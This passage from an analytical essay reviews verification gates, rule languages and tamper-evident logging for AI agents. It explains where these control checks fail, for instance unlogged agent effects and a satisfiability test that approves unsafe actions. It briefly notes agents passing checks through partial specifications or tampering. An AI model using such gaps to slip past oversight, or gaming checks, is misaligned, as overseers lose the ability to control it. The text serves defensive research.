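Zhou and colleagues also added random errors to the verifier's predictions, up to a fifth of the range of possible states. The gate still let through no violations in 100 episodes, though the share of solver calls saved fell from 63.5% to 44.5%. This is only mildly reassuring, because random errors fall in both directions. If a real battery has lost capacity with age, a verifier that uses its original capacity is wrong in the same direction every time.

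### When "satisfiable" is taken to mean "safe"

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate meant to hold even against a superhuman agent. The agent must state each action as a short structured record, such as a transfer of 250. A fixed program translates the record into logic, and Z3, an automatic solver, looks for values that satisfy the current state, the action and the safety rules together. The gate allows the action if Z3 finds such values and blocks it if none exist.

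The second half of this rule is unsound in general. The tank shows why, with a proposal to add 9 litres when up to 2 litres of rain may fall:

```
State, action and rule:       next = 90 + 9 + w,  0 ≤ w ≤ 2,  next ≤ 100
Solver:                       satisfiable, for example with w = 0

State, action and violation:  next = 90 + 9 + w,  0 ≤ w ≤ 2,  next > 100
Solver:                       satisfiable, for example with w = 2
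```

The first answer shows that the tank might stay within its limit, which is true if the day is dry. A gate that relied on it would open the valve, and the tank could overflow. To establish safety, the gate has to ask the second question and accept only if the solver finds no solution. (It should also confirm that the state and action are consistent with each other, because contradictory inputs have no solutions of any kind.)

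The two tests agree if the state and action leave exactly one possible outcome. For example, if the rain is fixed at zero, the next level is 99, so the rule holds and no violation exists. If the rain is fixed at 2 litres, both tests would block the action.

In their main theorem, Wu and colleagues infer from a satisfiable formula that the new state obeys the rules, and they repeat the step in an appendix proof. But their formal model gives each action a single result, and their published traces fix the state to constants. In one trace, an agent that has already transferred 350 of a daily limit of 500 asks to transfer another 250. The solver has no values to choose, and the new total of 600 would exceed the limit, so the gate correctly blocks the transfer.

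The check can wrongly allow an action when a value is missing from the record of the state. The second test scenario has a rule that an agent may not move to the public internet after reading confidential data. If the record omitted whether the agent had read any, the solver could set that value to false and find the move satisfiable. Asking the solver to look for a violation instead would fix this, because it would find one if any possible value for the missing fact broke the rule.

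The main benchmark contains 90 cases: 30 attempts to get around a limit by splitting payments, 30 attempts to change the rules, and 30 legitimate payments. With five language models as agents, the gate scored 100% and raised no false alarms. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. A conventional filter that checks each request separately scored 50% with four of the five models, and a language model acting as judge scored between 43% and 100%. Z3 took an average of 0.44 milliseconds per decision.

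These results show that keeping a running total stops split payments, which a filter without memory can't do. They don't test the theorem's weak step, because every case has a fully determined state. Wu and colleagues present the cases as illustrations and admit that the gate can prove only that an action breaks no written rule.

### Rules that people write by hand

In 2025, Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun published AgentSpec, a language for writing rules for agents. They don't claim that it proves anything about an agent's behaviour. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to test and a response. For example, if an agent is about to run code that deletes files, the system might stop it or ask the user. A rule can also have the language model reconsider its action, which returns the decision to the untrusted part of the system.

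In one set of tests, hand-written rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, and all the traffic violations tested with self-driving cars. The checks took milliseconds. Like a proof checker, a rule gives the same answer each time it checks the same action, but the figures measure only how well the rules recognised the dangers in these tests.

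The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For household robots, 95.56% of the actions its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. In driving, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. A gate that enforced these household rules perfectly would still let through nearly three in ten hazards, because the rules don't cover them.

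A gate could instead require an agent to make checkable claims about its action. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) ask the agent to declare which tool it is using, on what data and with what effect. They compare each claim with facts held on a server. If a claim contradicts those facts, the system refuses the action, and if something is missing, it sends the action to a human for review. A matching claim gives the agent no new authority, so a persuasive explanation can't widen its permissions.

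Zhu and Wang tested 96 contradictory requests and none got through, but they had written the requests themselves. In another test, adapted from a public benchmark, existing controls had already stopped or held back all 12 attacks. The new check refused them outright.

### Deployment failures as terms in the bound

Logs can provide evidence of what an agent did after the gate let it act. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a system in which a gateway signs each decision to allow or deny an action, a separate component carries out allowed actions, and a recorder seals every event in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A validator later checks the log against a contract that lists what the agent may do. For example, if an agent that may only look up share prices places an order, its log will fail the check.

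Their theorem limits the probability that an attacker can produce a record that passes the check although the real run broke one of the system's guarantees. In outline, it is at most:

> probability of forging a signature or making two records share a fingerprint + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The first part is negligible if standard cryptography holds. The other terms stand for failures in the deployed system:

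| Term | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| ε_tc | The agent caused an effect that never entered the log |
| ε_dep | A step depended on information that the log doesn't declare |
| ε_clock | The recorder's clock ran backwards |

The seL4 project lists its assumptions beside the theorem, whereas Rhodes and Kang include three of theirs in the bound itself. The bound shows that better cryptography won't help if the agent can act without leaving a record. Engineers can also use it to decide what to work on. To make ε_tc small, Rhodes and Kang give only one component the credentials to change anything and require it to log each change first. A leaked password would defeat this, so ε_tc doesn't fall to zero.

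The paper gives no values for the three terms. If each were at most one in a thousand, the bound would be about 0.3%, but such rates would be hard to establish against a determined attacker. The theorem also assumes that the gateway and recorder are sound, so it has no term for the compromise of either.

The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which was 66% of the running time for the smallest task and 4.4% for a batch of 50. It rejected every altered record in 10,000 trials of each of two kinds of attack. Rhodes and Kang say this confirms the mechanism but doesn't establish security. They also point out that if a contract permits a harmful action, the record of that action will be valid.

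Such systems can rely on more assumptions than their names suggest. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes the trusted core of a similar logging system as "verified" but lists machine-checked verification as future work.

### Code as the output closest to a proof

When an agent writes a program, the gate can check the finished code before anyone runs it, as the packet-filter gates of the 1990s did. ARIA redirected its programme to this kind of work. Until recently, most experiments with verified AI-written code used small exercises that came with a formal specification, while real bug reports are vague and concern large programs.

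*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) attaches formal specifications and proofs to all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from Python projects. In one problem, a chart-drawing library cut off the tops of some histograms because it computed the wrong boundaries. The specification requires the corrected boundaries to enclose every point and to touch an outermost point on each side. Without the second requirement, boundaries that were far too large would pass and squash the histogram into a corner.

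A repair usually calls other functions in the project, and verifying all of them would take too long. Ma and colleagues therefore use axioms to describe what those functions do, and test the axioms on random inputs and on inputs chosen to break them. They also check that the original faulty code fails the specification. The proof covers a version of the repair written in a language the verifier accepts, so somebody still has to establish that the Python version behaves the same way. For two of their three verification systems, they compare the projects' code with a Python translation written by an AI agent, and call this the weakest link in the guarantee.

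Claude Opus 4.8 then attempted the problems. About a quarter of its repairs that passed every hidden test still did the wrong thing on at least one input.

| What the agent worked from | Problems resolved |
|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 85.0% |
| The bug report and a specification the agent wrote itself | No improvement |
| The bug report and a correct formal specification | 95.1% |

Only 56% of the specifications the agent wrote passed an audit. Most of the faulty ones covered only part of the required behaviour, like a histogram rule that requires only a box around every point. An agent can prove that it has met such a specification and still leave the bug in place, even without the tampering seen in the xv6 project.

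The 95.1% result cannot yet be achieved on new bugs, because the pipeline used the known repair and the hidden tests to write the correct specifications, and neither exists when somebody first reports a bug. Still, the result suggests that people who can state precisely what a repair should do will get more from a coding agent, and that a proof is most useful when the specification comes from somewhere other than the agent.

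### How the settings compare

The table compares these systems with two harder settings on the features that let a theorem prover ignore who wrote a proof.

| Setting | Closed formal semantics | Cheap exact checking | No side effects | Stable specification | Weakest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repairs (Ma and colleagues) | Nearly, but axioms stand in for other functions | Yes, once a proof exists | Yes, until somebody runs the code | Each repair needs a new one | Specification |
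| Home battery (Zhou and colleagues) | In simulation only | Yes | No, but the solver can always continue safely | Yes | Semantics |
| Payments and data access (Wu and colleagues) | Yes, if the record of the state is complete | Yes | No | Fixed, but may omit a danger | Specification |
| Code, robots and cars (AgentSpec) | No | Yes, for rules that don't consult a model | No | Rules may miss hazards | Specification |
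| Logged tool use (Rhodes and Kang) | Only for effects that enter the log | Yes | No, and the full check comes after the action | Depends on the contract | Semantics |
| Electricity grid | Physics is well known, but demand is uncertain | For one schedule, but not for every state | No, and demand continues after a refusal | Mostly | Checking |
| Open-ended assistant | No, because it would have to include people | Only for narrow prohibitions | No | No | Specification |

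The grid's greatest weakness is checking, closely followed by side effects. In the power-station experiment, a check took less than a millisecond, but the verifier had to follow only one schedule from one known state. A grid operator also has to know that the system would survive the sudden loss of a power line from any state the schedule might lead to, which current exact methods can't establish.

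All four features are weak for the assistant, but the specification matters most because without one there is nothing to prove. A user who asks for help with a difficult letter to a relative can't state in logic what would make the letter good. A gate could still stop the assistant from sending the letter without permission or attaching a confidential file, but those checks wouldn't test whether the letter was kind or cruel.
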